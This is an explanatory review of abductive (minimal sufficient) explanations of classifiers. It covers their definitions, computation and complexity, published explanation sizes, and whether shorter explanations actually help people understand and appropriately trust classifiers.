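# Do minimal formal explanations of classifiers help people understand them?

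## What is a minimal formal explanation, and why is it expected to help people?

A minimal formal explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the values of the other features, and from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence have computed such sets since 2018. They want explanations that can be proved mathematically, and they want them short because they expect people to understand short explanations more easily. That expectation is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it far less than they have tested their algorithms.

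### Features, instances and sufficient sets

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of features, such as a person's age or the colour of a pixel. A bank's classifier might use only two yes/no features of a loan applicant, whether they have a regular income and whether they have a guarantor, and approve the loan if at least one answer is yes. It would then approve an applicant with a regular income but no guarantor. This applicant is the instance, meaning the input whose classification needs explaining.

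Suppose the income stays at yes while the guarantor changes. The loan goes through either way. Now keep the guarantor at no and let the income change: without an income, the applicant gets a refusal. Income alone therefore guarantees the approval. A set of features with this property is a sufficient set. Hold its features at the instance's values, and the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, states the condition as a formula. Call the classifier κ, the instance v and its class c. A set X of features is sufficient when

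for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

"Every input" covers all combinations of values, including ones that no real applicant has. *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking* (2026), an application to tech workplaces, states the guarantee in terms of people: anyone who shares the individual's values on those features will get the same prediction.

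The complete list of features is always sufficient, because only the instance itself matches it on every feature. Sufficiency alone would therefore allow a bank to answer "because of everything in your file". To rule this out, researchers ask for an abductive explanation, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. The applicant with an income and no guarantor has one abductive explanation, {income}. An applicant with both has two, {income} and {guarantor}, and either correctly explains the approval. An applicant with neither has one explanation for the refusal, which contains both features.

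"Minimal" has two meanings here, and the loan example is too small to separate them. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe an invented university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four. That decision has three abductive explanations:

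- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first-time application and the exam
- first-time application, the exam and good grades

Each is subset-minimal, meaning it contains no smaller sufficient set. The middle one, for instance, is no longer sufficient without the exam, because the classifier rejects a first-time applicant with work experience who has neither the exam nor the grades. Only the pair is a minimum-size explanation, one with the fewest features of all the abductive explanations for the instance. A subset-minimal explanation can still include three of the four features.

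A contrastive explanation shows why the classifier did not choose another class. It is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed.

### Two origins of one definition

Two groups arrived at the definition independently. Shih and colleagues worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and output yes when that probability reaches a threshold. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that gives the same output as the classifier for every possible input, and derived the explanations from the chart. They called these prime implicant explanations, after the term in logic for a minimal combination of conditions that makes a formula true.

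Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, based their method on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. The observation is the predicted class, and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. The method applies to any model that can be written as logical or numerical constraints, provided that a solver can decide whether one statement follows from the others. They tried it on neural networks.

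*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) gives the example of a small network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs class 1 when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is above zero. For the input (1, 0), x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 equals 0.5, so the class is 1. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to −0.5 and the class becomes 0, so x₁ has to stay in the explanation. Changing x₂ to 1 raises the sum to 1.5 and the class stays the same, so x₂ can be dropped. The abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}. The network computes the same "one or the other" rule as the imaginary bank, and the solver recovers the relevant part of that rule from the arithmetic.

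In *Trustable Explainable AI*, an invited talk at a conference on logical solvers, Marques-Silva (2026) treats the two definitions as equivalent and notes that "abductive explanation" is now the more common term. Many authors also use "sufficient reason".

Work on neural networks often uses a weaker guarantee, which holds only while the remaining features stay within a fixed distance of the instance's values. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition because it makes the computation more feasible. Such an explanation gives no assurance about an input that has the same values for the listed features but differs widely in the others.

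### The case for proofs

The proponents were reacting to heuristic explanations, which a program estimates by sampling or approximation. LIME, one of the best known, samples inputs near the instance and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. SHAP scores each feature by approximating Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Anchors, which is closer to the formal approach, uses sampling to search for a set of features that very probably fixes the class.

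In a fictional example from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, a bank approves Bessie's loan and declines Clive's, but gives both the same reasons: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. A proof that the reasons are sufficient for the decision would rule this out. If those two conditions guaranteed approval, Clive, who meets them, would have his loan. They add that earlier tests found such clashes up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. That figure is a maximum from tests by proponents of formal explanations, but a single clash is enough to show that an explanation does not account for the decision.

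In a 2026 talk, Marques-Silva makes the same argument, calling guarantees of rigour "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI" and citing proofs that the usual way of applying Shapley values to classifiers can mislead human decision makers. Marques-Silva also acknowledges that computing explanations with the full guarantee has seen no observable improvement for neural networks since the first experiments. Publicly available explanation programs have also turned out to contain bugs, which undermine the guarantees they issue.

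Proponents also target models that people regard as explaining themselves, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks one question after another until it reaches an answer, so the natural explanation is the list of questions along the way. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey gives an example from a tree trained on tic-tac-toe, where the path for one instance tests five squares. The x's in the bottom-right and top-right squares already settle the prediction, so the other three tests are redundant. The survey calls the two-square version "far more *intuitive*". It is a theorem about the tree that the two squares suffice, but the survey's truth table cannot establish that readers find them more intuitive.

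### The assumption about people

Statements of this second sort have appeared in the field from the start. In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues describe small explanations as "generally accepted as easier for human decision makers to understand". They then equate the quality of an explanation with the number of features in it, so the belief about people becomes a quantity that a solver can minimise. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev justify minimality by Occam's razor, the maxim that the simpler of two adequate accounts is preferable. Bassan and colleagues report a "prevailing consensus" that smaller sets are more informative or meaningful. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) call the smallest provably sufficient set the "gold-standard objective", but note that most work settles for subset-minimal sets because they are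 easier to compute.

There is a good reason to want some form of minimality, since without it the whole input would count as an explanation. This reason supports removing features that do no work. It does not show that a reader of two features will understand the classifier better than a reader of four. To get from one to the other takes a chain of claims, and experiments can examine each link:

1. Minimal explanations are small. The definition does not promise this. If a classifier's answer flips whenever any single feature flips, its only abductive explanation for an instance is the complete list of features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves concede that formal explanations may be too large for the cognitive limits of human decision makers.
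2. Small explanations are easier to process: people read them faster and make fewer mistakes in applying them.
3. Explanations that are easier to process give people a truer picture of the classifier, so that they can say what it will do with other inputs and what would change its answer.
4. A truer picture leads to well-placed trust. People follow the classifier where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong.

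The claim about processing usually relies on psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that an item can be a whole chunk of familiar material, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A solver that counts features does not account for this grouping. Five features that a loan officer thinks of together as "credit history" may take less effort to process than two unfamiliar ones.

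### Measuring understanding

Most later evidence depends on what the experimenters asked people to do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes several simple tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation and work out what would have to change to get a different output. In another task, they choose the better of two explanations, which measures preference.

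Lage and colleagues use a similar set of tasks. Besides simulation, they use verification, in which people judge whether a proposed output fits the explanation and the input. They also give people a change to the input and ask whether it makes a difference. This is easier than the counterfactual simulation in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), where people have to find a change that works. Lage and colleagues record accuracy, response time and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5.

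In the admissions example, how well a reader seems to understand the classifier depends on which question the experimenter asks. Suppose the reader learns that work experience and good grades guaranteed the admission of an applicant who had all four features. The reader can then be certain that someone else with both would be admitted, even if that person had failed the exam and applied before. But the explanation doesn't settle whether the original applicant would still get in with poor grades. A reader who took the two features as requirements would say no. The correct answer is yes, because work experience, a first-time application and passing the exam are together also sufficient. In fact, no single change would reverse this applicant's admission.

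It also matters whether a task tests people's understanding of the explanation or of the classifier behind it. In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants could consult the explanation while answering. It was a handwritten set of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, and it covered many cases at once, whereas an abductive explanation accounts for a single decision. Correct answers in such a task show that people can apply a text, which reflects how easily they process it more than how well they understand a trained model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) has separate categories for interpreting an explanation correctly and interpreting the model's behaviour.

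Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a study relevant to the case for proofs. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted stretch and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. Each person had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The researchers had built the data, so they knew which stretch determined the class and could make the highlight overlap with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well above chance.

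These highlights resemble the output of feature-scoring methods. They had not been proven sufficient or minimised, so the result does not transfer directly to abductive explanations. It does suggest that correctness, which a proof guarantees, helps readers but is not enough on its own. The study also shows that one measure cannot replace another, since some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

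*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) scores people's "objective" understanding of features by comparing the three features they consider most important with SHAP's ranking. A high score means that people agree with a heuristic explanation, and proponents of formal methods dispute that such a ranking soundly describes the classifier.

### Measuring trust

Trust is an attitude, and most studies measure it with questionnaires. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines it, following research on automation, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, namely how often people follow the classifier's output. Researchers sometimes blur the two terms, and the same framework cites a study that measured trust by how often people followed a system's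 predictions. Researchers study trust far more than reliance. The healthcare review lists 29 studies under trust and two under reliance.

People who rely on a classifier may be following its wrong outputs as well as its right ones, so a high rate of reliance is not in itself a good result. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who look for attacks on drones, therefore records each person's decision before and after they see the AI's advice and explanation. One score measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and a second measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Reliance is appropriate when both scores are high. If a shorter explanation only made a classifier more persuasive, the first score would rise and the second would fall, and a questionnaire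 might record the change as a gain in trust.

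## How is a minimal explanation computed, and why does its size vary?

The argument for minimal explanations starts from the claim that they are small. Their size depends on the classifier, the instance, and how a program searches for them. Most programs stop at the first subset-minimal explanation they find, and the same program can find a longer or shorter one if it checks the features in a different order.

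### Dropping features one at a time

The standard method is the deletion algorithm. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018, and Marques-Silva traces the idea back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It relies on a solver, a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. The steps are:

1. Fix every feature at the instance's value.
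2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver for an input that matches the instance on every feature still fixed but gets a different class.
4. If the solver proves that there is no such input, the fixed features still guarantee the class, and the freed feature stays free. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again, because it belongs in the explanation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature.

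The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. The program needs to try freeing each feature only once, so a classifier with 20 features takes 20 solver queries. Suppose freeing a feature would let the class change while ten others are fixed, and the program later frees three of those ten. Freeing the feature would still let the class change, because any change that was possible with ten features fixed is also possible with seven.

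The search can also start from a smaller set, as long as that set is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest checking heuristic explanations this way. The solver first tests whether the features in the explanation guarantee the class, and if they do, the algorithm removes any redundant ones.

### Two cars

*Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that judges whether a car is acceptable, trained for a study of how people rate explanations. It uses six features and is simple enough to explain by hand. The classifier computes a car's score by adding a constant of −1.67 to six coefficients, one for the value of each feature. A low price, for example, has a coefficient of 0.94, and a very high price has a coefficient of −1.11. The classifier judges the car acceptable if the score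 is above 0. The calculations here use the published coefficients, which are rounded to two decimal places.

When a feature is free, only its worst value matters. A feature's drop is its current coefficient minus its lowest possible one, which is how much score the car would lose in the worst case. Features can be free together as long as their drops add up to less than the score.

| Feature | Expensive car | Drop | Cheap car | Drop |
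|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying price | high | 0.66 | low | 2.05 |
| Maintenance cost | high | 0.68 | low | 1.65 |
| Doors | four | 0.73 | five | 0.79 |
| Seats | four | 4.24 | four | 4.24 |
| Boot | big | 1.06 | big | 1.06 |
| Safety | medium | 3.52 | high | 4.22 |
| **Score** | **0.63** | | **3.75** | |

Both cars are acceptable. The expensive car has a score of 0.63, and its smallest drop is 0.66, so no feature can be freed and the only abductive explanation is the complete list of six. The gap of 0.03 is within the possible rounding error, so it might be possible to free the price with the exact coefficients. The explanation includes the car's high price, even though it counts against the car, because a very high price would count against it even more.

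Maruf and colleagues explain the same car with just two features, its four seats and medium safety rating. Their method weighs a car's good points against the bad points it actually has, and these two features are just enough to outweigh the bad points. They don't guarantee the decision, because a car with the same seats and safety rating but the worst values for everything else would score −2.50.

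The cheap car has more room. If the program frees the features with the smallest drops first, it can free the doors, the boot and the maintenance cost, for a total of 3.50. The price no longer fits, which leaves an explanation of three features: price, seats and safety. If the program starts with the price and then tries maintenance, the total is already 3.70 and nothing else fits. The explanation is then doors, boot, seats and safety. There are four abductive explanations in all:

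- price, seats and safety
- doors, boot, seats and safety
- maintenance, boot, seats and safety
- maintenance, doors, seats and safety

An instance can have far more than four explanations. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) listed the explanations for 94,174 instances from 37 datasets, stopping at a million per instance. The number per instance ranged from one to that limit and averaged about 29,200. A person who receives one explanation is therefore often seeing one of thousands of equally correct ones.

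Marques-Silva and colleagues suggest that features which occur in many of an instance's explanations are likely to be more relevant. The cheap car shows a weakness in this measure. The price occurs in only one explanation and the doors in two, so the count ranks the doors higher. But the price occurs in only one because its effect is large enough to replace two other features when combined with seats and safety.

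### Searching for the smallest explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues use a different algorithm to guarantee a minimum-size explanation. It starts with the guess that no features are needed, then uses the solver to look for an input that matches the instance on the guessed features but has a different class. If there is one, the algorithm records the features on which this input differs from the instance. Every explanation must include at least one of them, because the class could change if they were all free to change. The next guess is a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set containing at least one feature from each group recorded so far.

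For the cheap car, the search could go like this:

1. Guess no features. The same car with two seats would score −0.49, so every explanation must include the seats.
2. Guess seats. With low safety the car would score −0.47, so every explanation must include safety.
3. Guess seats and safety. With a very high price, two doors and a small boot, the score would be −0.15. Every explanation must include at least one of price, doors and boot.
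4. Guess seats, safety and doors. With a very high price, very high maintenance and a small boot, the score would be −1.01. Every explanation must include at least one of price, maintenance and boot.
5. Guess seats, safety and price. Even with the worst maintenance, doors and boot, the score is still 0.25, so these three features are sufficient.

No explanation can be smaller, because no smaller set satisfies the requirements from the first four steps. The search took five queries, one fewer than the deletion algorithm, but this was lucky, since guessing the boot instead of the price in step 5 would have led to another round. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

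The requirements in this example are also contrastive explanations, because each is a minimal set of features that could change the decision. According to Marques-Silva's survey, every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the contrastive explanations for the instance, and vice versa. This also shows why the explanation for the expensive car needs all six features. Changing any one of them to its worst value makes the car unacceptable, so each feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, and an abductive explanation has to include all six.

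### How hard is the search?

For most kinds of classifier, finding a minimum-size explanation is much harder than finding a subset-minimal one, and better programming is unlikely to close the gap. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a solution may take far longer. The minimum-size problem is, in general, hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ), which contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question instantly.

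The extra level comes from having one search inside another. To decide whether there is an explanation with at most five features, a program must search through the possible sets of five. For each set, it must also search through the values of all the other features to check that no combination of them changes the class. The deletion algorithm does only the inner search, once per feature.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard both tasks are for different classifiers with yes/no features:

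| Classifier | Checking that a set is sufficient | Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Neural network with hidden layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A coNP-complete check is among the hardest problems in the class coNP, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. The deletion algorithm needs only one check per feature, but it can still take a long time because each check can be slow. In 2018 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, finding a subset-minimal explanation for a 784-pixel image took about 53 seconds on average, using networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. They didn't find a minimum-size explanation for any of these images within an hour.

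Barceló and colleagues use these results to rank classifiers by interpretability, calling one kind more interpretable than another if questions about it are easier to compute. They don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability. Their ranking reflects how hard explanations are to compute, which may have little to do with how well people understand them.

Explanations are easiest to compute for linear classifiers. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that freeing the features with the smallest drops first always gives a minimum-size explanation, so the program only needs to sort the drops. The task resembles the NP-hard problem of packing a bag with items of different weights and values, but it is easy because every feature counts equally toward the explanation's size.

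The method also works for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as independent evidence about the class. In one example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of four stations. For one listener classified as young, the score is 2.56 and the four drops are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. The third and fourth stations can be freed, which leaves the first two as the explanation. The third has a drop of zero because the listener's answer already counts against "young" as strongly as it can. A feature with a drop of zero never appears in an abductive explanation.

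For a decision tree, a program can list every path that leads to a different class, along with the features on which the instance conflicts with that path. Fixing at least one conflicting feature per path rules out all of those paths, so a minimal hitting set of these lists is an abductive explanation. A subset-minimal explanation can be found in polynomial time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes in its summary of earlier results that finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

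Minimal explanations are also easy to compute for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class. To check whether a set of features can be left out, an algorithm only has to set them to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the class is the same both times, it is the same for everything in between. Marques-Silva gives the example of a student with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 who receives an A. Changing the first mark to 0 would lower the grade to a C, and changing the second to 0 would lower it to an E, so the explanation has to include both. The other two marks can be anything from 0 to 10 without affecting the grade.

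Random forests, which take a majority vote among many decision trees, are hard to explain in the worst case. In a 2022 survey, Marques-Silva reports that solvers can in practice handle forests with thousands of nodes, but neural networks with only a few tens of neurons. Researchers have since dealt with larger networks by restricting how far the free features can vary or by replacing exact queries with approximate bounds. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) take the second approach, calculating bounds on a network's output and using them to discard features. A set that is minimal according to these bounds may not be truly minimal, so they also estimate how large the difference could be.

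### What makes an explanation longer or shorter

Of these causes, programmers can control the order of deletion most directly. It matters most for images, which have hundreds of features and no obvious place to start. Ignatiev and colleagues explained how a network distinguishes a handwritten 1 from a 3 by removing pixels from the explanation one by one, from the top left corner to the bottom right. The remaining pixels were concentrated at the bottom because the algorithm reached them last. They call this result logically correct but concede that it gives users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, produced different explanations of the same decision.

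Later programs choose the order by measuring how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. *VeriX* (2022) reports that this gives much smaller and "more sensible" explanations than a random order. It also proposes size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy an explanation is, an idea it credits to an anonymous reviewer. But all of these explanations come with the same proof, so a shorter one is no more correct. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) improved the measure of sensitivity and reduced explanation size by 38% on a set of traffic sign images.

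Reordering the features may not shrink explanations much further. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) compares several orders on traffic signs and small photographs. The original *VeriX* order gave markedly larger explanations, but the other orders gave explanations of similar size, and the best improvement on the order used by Wu and colleagues was 9%. Boumazouza and colleagues don't need to choose an order, because their bounds don't require going through the features one at a time.

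The size of a minimal explanation also depends on how the features are encoded. The car classifier has six features with three or four possible values each, 21 values in total. Some solvers only accept yes/no features, so a programmer might replace "price" with four of them, one each for low, medium, high and very high. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that this conversion adds features. If the solver treats the 21 yes/no features as independent, the smallest explanation for the cheap car grows from three features to seven, even though the classifier and the car haven't changed. The explanation now includes both "the price is low" and "the price is not very high", because no constraint rules out a price that is both low and very high.

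Adding the rule that each car has exactly one price, one number of seats and so on brings the minimum back to three. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) generalizes this idea by giving the solver background knowledge about which combinations of values can occur. This made abductive explanations substantially shorter, but contrastive explanations became longer because some of the changes they had relied on were impossible.

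The range of values each feature can take affects the explanation, even when every combination of values is possible. The number of seats has a large drop because two-seaters score so badly. If a dealer sells no two-seaters, the worst remaining option is more than four seats, and the drop falls from 4.24 to 0.20. The expensive car then needs five features instead of six, and the cheap car needs only its price and safety rating. The explanations are shorter because their guarantee no longer covers two-seaters.

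Different classifiers can also need explanations of different sizes for the same instance. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks to recognise the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one member's voting record, the neural networks' explanations contained three to five votes, while the smallest explanations from an earlier Bayesian network classifier contained nine. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that the neural networks may generalise better, but one voting record is very little evidence for that. A shorter explanation shows that the classifier can reach its decision from fewer votes, but not whether relying on so few is good.

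The remaining cause of variation in size is the distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. In a linear classifier, the score determines how far it can drop before the class changes. A car with a high score can lose several good features and still be classified as acceptable, while a car scoring just above 0 may need all of them. Borderline decisions therefore tend to get the longest explanations.

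There are exceptions. A car with very high price and maintenance costs, five doors, four seats, a big boot and high safety scores 0.05, so it is even closer to the boundary than the expensive car. But its price and maintenance are already at their worst and have drops of zero, so its explanation contains four features rather than six.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) provides some evidence from linear classifiers that abstain when the score is too close to the boundary. On seven of ten datasets, minimum-size explanations were longer for abstentions than for decisions. For spam detection, they averaged 44 features for abstentions and 28 for decisions. This is not a clean test, because an explanation of an abstention has to keep the score between two limits, whereas an explanation of a decision only has to keep it on one side of a single limit. Fernandes and Rocha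 think this is the likely reason for the difference. Wu and colleagues found a related pattern in neural networks, where explanation size helps detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

This is a problem for the idea that formal explanations help people by being short. A loan applicant who was only just refused, or a doctor unsure about a diagnosis, probably has more reason to want an explanation than someone with a clear-cut case, but is likely to get a longer one. It also complicates experiments that compare short and long abductive explanations of different instances, because the short ones will tend to come from clear decisions and the long ones from borderline decisions. People might do better with the short ones because the decisions are easier to predict. The cheap car avoids this problem because its three-feature and four-feature explanations describe the same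 decision, so comparing them would test length without changing how close the decision was.

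## How small are minimal explanations in practice?

The published average size of a minimal explanation ranges from fewer than two features for a breast cancer classifier to about 500 pixels for a picture of a handwritten digit. Several of the newest figures for neural networks come from methods designed to speed up the search for explanations. For example, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) starts the search on a shrunken copy of the network.

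In the table, "full" marks a guarantee that covers every input. The other guarantees hold only near the instance, and the radius is how far each feature outside the explanation can change.

| Data | Features | Classifier | Guarantee | Average size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress votes | 16 | neural network | full | subset-minimal 4.6, minimum-size 3.5 | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Glass | 9 | neural network | full | subset-minimal 7.8, minimum-size 7.7 | Ignatiev and colleagues |
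| Hepatitis | 19 | neural network | full | subset-minimal 11.4, minimum-size 9.4 | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Digits, two classes | 784 | neural network | full | subset-minimal 501 | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Vertebral column | 6 | linear | full | subset-minimal 4.4, minimum-size 4.3 | Fernandes and Rocha |
| Breast cancer | 30 | linear | full | subset-minimal 1.7, minimum-size 1.7 | Fernandes and Rocha |
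| Spam | 57 | linear | full | subset-minimal 30.2, minimum-size 28.2 | Fernandes and Rocha |
| Sonar | 60 | linear | full | subset-minimal 52.4, minimum-size 42.3 | Fernandes and Rocha |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 784 | linear | full | subset-minimal 361, minimum-size 253 | Fernandes and Rocha |
| Breast cancer | 30 | neural additive model | radius 0.01 | deletion 16.3, minimum-size 4.0 | Bassan and colleagues, 2026 |
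| Loan repayment | 20 | neural additive model | radius 0.5 | deletion 3.8, minimum-size 3.8 | Bassan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Creditworthiness | 23 | neural additive model | radius 0.5 | deletion 9.5, minimum-size 5.6 | Bassan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Digits | 784 | fully connected network | radius 0.05 | VeriX+ 280, with FAME 224 | Boumazouza and colleagues |
| Digits | 784 | convolutional network | radius 0.05 | VeriX+ 160, with FAME 114 | Boumazouza and colleagues |
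| Traffic signs | 32 × 32 pixels | fully connected network | radius 0.01 | VeriX+ 313, with FAME 333 | Boumazouza and colleagues |
| Traffic signs | 32 × 32 pixels | convolutional network | radius 0.01 | VeriX+ 338, with FAME 322 | Boumazouza and colleagues |
| Digits | 784 | neural network | near the instance | after 100 seconds: deletion 409, abstraction 204 | Bassan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Traffic signs | 32 × 32 pixels | neural network | near the instance | after 10,000 seconds: deletion 502, abstraction 231 | Bassan and colleagues, 2025 |

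### Tabular data

Ignatiev and colleagues explained every instance in 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On average, a subset-minimal explanation contained 60.5% of the features. They consider this a reasonable reduction that "may help a human interpret the outcomes". But the size varied widely between datasets. Explanations contained an average of fewer than five of the 16 votes in the congressional voting data, and almost eight of the nine measurements in the data on types of glass.

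Sizes also varied widely within a dataset. In one dataset with 14 features, explanations ranged from one feature to all 14. In nine of the 12 datasets, at least one instance had an explanation that listed every feature. A better search would not have helped much, because some minimum-size explanations also listed every feature in seven of the nine datasets for which the team could compute them.

On the nine datasets where the search for minimum-size explanations finished in time, these explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with 58.2% for subset-minimal ones. This amounts to a difference of 0.8 features per explanation, ranging from 0.1 for glass to 2.0 for hepatitis. For hepatitis, the average computing time rose from 0.06 seconds for subset-minimal explanations to 2.89 seconds for minimum-size ones. The published averages differ by more, about eight percentage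 points, because the figure for subset-minimal explanations also covers the three datasets where the minimum-size search did not finish in time. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage of minimum-size explanations questionable.

Minimum-size explanations are quick to compute for linear classifiers. When the classifier did not abstain, Fernandes and Rocha's program explained its decisions in less than four milliseconds on average for each of nine tabular datasets. Its explanations had between 0% and 22% fewer features than those of an earlier program that stops at a subset-minimal explanation.

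In these results, the number of features in a dataset is also a poor predictor of how long its explanations will be. Explanations for the breast cancer classifier need fewer than two of its 30 features on average, while those for the sonar classifier need 42 of its 60. A better solver could not shorten the sonar explanations, because they are already as small as the full guarantee allows.

In the same study, the minimum-size explanations for abstentions on heart disease data average 6.84 features, while the earlier program's explanations average 6.61. These averages cannot both be right if the two programs explained the same instances under the same definition, because a minimum-size explanation cannot be longer than another explanation of the same instance.

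### Tests that a decision tree did not need

For a decision tree, the obvious baseline for an explanation is the path. A path usually leaves out many features already, but some of its tests can be redundant, as in the tic-tac-toe tree.

Suppose the bank that accepts either an income or a guarantor uses a tree that tests for an income first, and for a guarantor only if there is no income. For an applicant with a guarantor but no income, the path is "no income, has a guarantor". The abductive explanation is {guarantor}, because this applicant would get the loan with or without an income. If the tree tests for a guarantor first, the path for applicants with an income and no guarantor has a redundant test instead. Every tree for this rule that tests one feature at a time has such a path.

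A path through a decision tree can be longer than its minimal explanation by any amount. If a bank accepted any of ten grounds for a loan and checked them in turn, an applicant who met only the last would go through ten tests, but that one feature would be enough to explain the approval. If an applicant failed all ten tests, explaining the refusal would require all ten features. We therefore can't tell from a tree's depth how much its explanations can shrink.

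Redundant tests can mislead a reader. Given the path "no income, has a guarantor", a reader might think that having no income counted in the applicant's favour, but the tree tested income only because of the order of its questions. Removing the income test corrects this impression, whether or not one condition is easier to read than two.

### Guarantees near the instance

For neural networks, researchers usually prove only the weaker guarantee. The region it covers, called a ball of radius ε, contains every input whose features all lie within a distance ε of the instance's values. With the same symbols as before, a set X of features is sufficient within the ball when

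for every input x: if |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Boumazouza and colleagues use a radius of 0.05 for handwritten digits. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel outside the explanation can change by about 13 of the 255 steps in a standard greyscale image. A black pixel can become very dark grey at most, so the proof covers only pictures that look almost identical to the original.

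A minimum-size explanation can grow as the radius increases but never shrink, because any set that is sufficient within a large ball is also sufficient within a smaller one. At a radius of zero the input cannot change, so the empty set is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues measured this growth in their 2026 paper on neural additive models, with features rescaled to make their values comparable:

| Radius | Breast cancer (30 features) | Loan repayment (20) | Creditworthiness (23) |
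|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.0 | too few cases | too few cases |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The average explanation sizes roughly doubled when the radius increased from 0.1 to 0.5, although the classifiers stayed the same. An explanation may therefore have only two features because the decision is simple or because the guarantee covers only a small radius, and a reader who doesn't know the radius cannot tell which.

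These averages also leave some instances out. Bassan and colleagues excluded trivial cases, such as those where the explanation contained every feature, and at a radius of 0.01 two of the datasets had too few cases left for a meaningful average. Boumazouza and colleagues averaged only over images whose class could change within the ball. For all other images the explanation is empty, which means that no change within the radius would alter the class, not that the network ignored the picture.

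### Faster searches for neural networks

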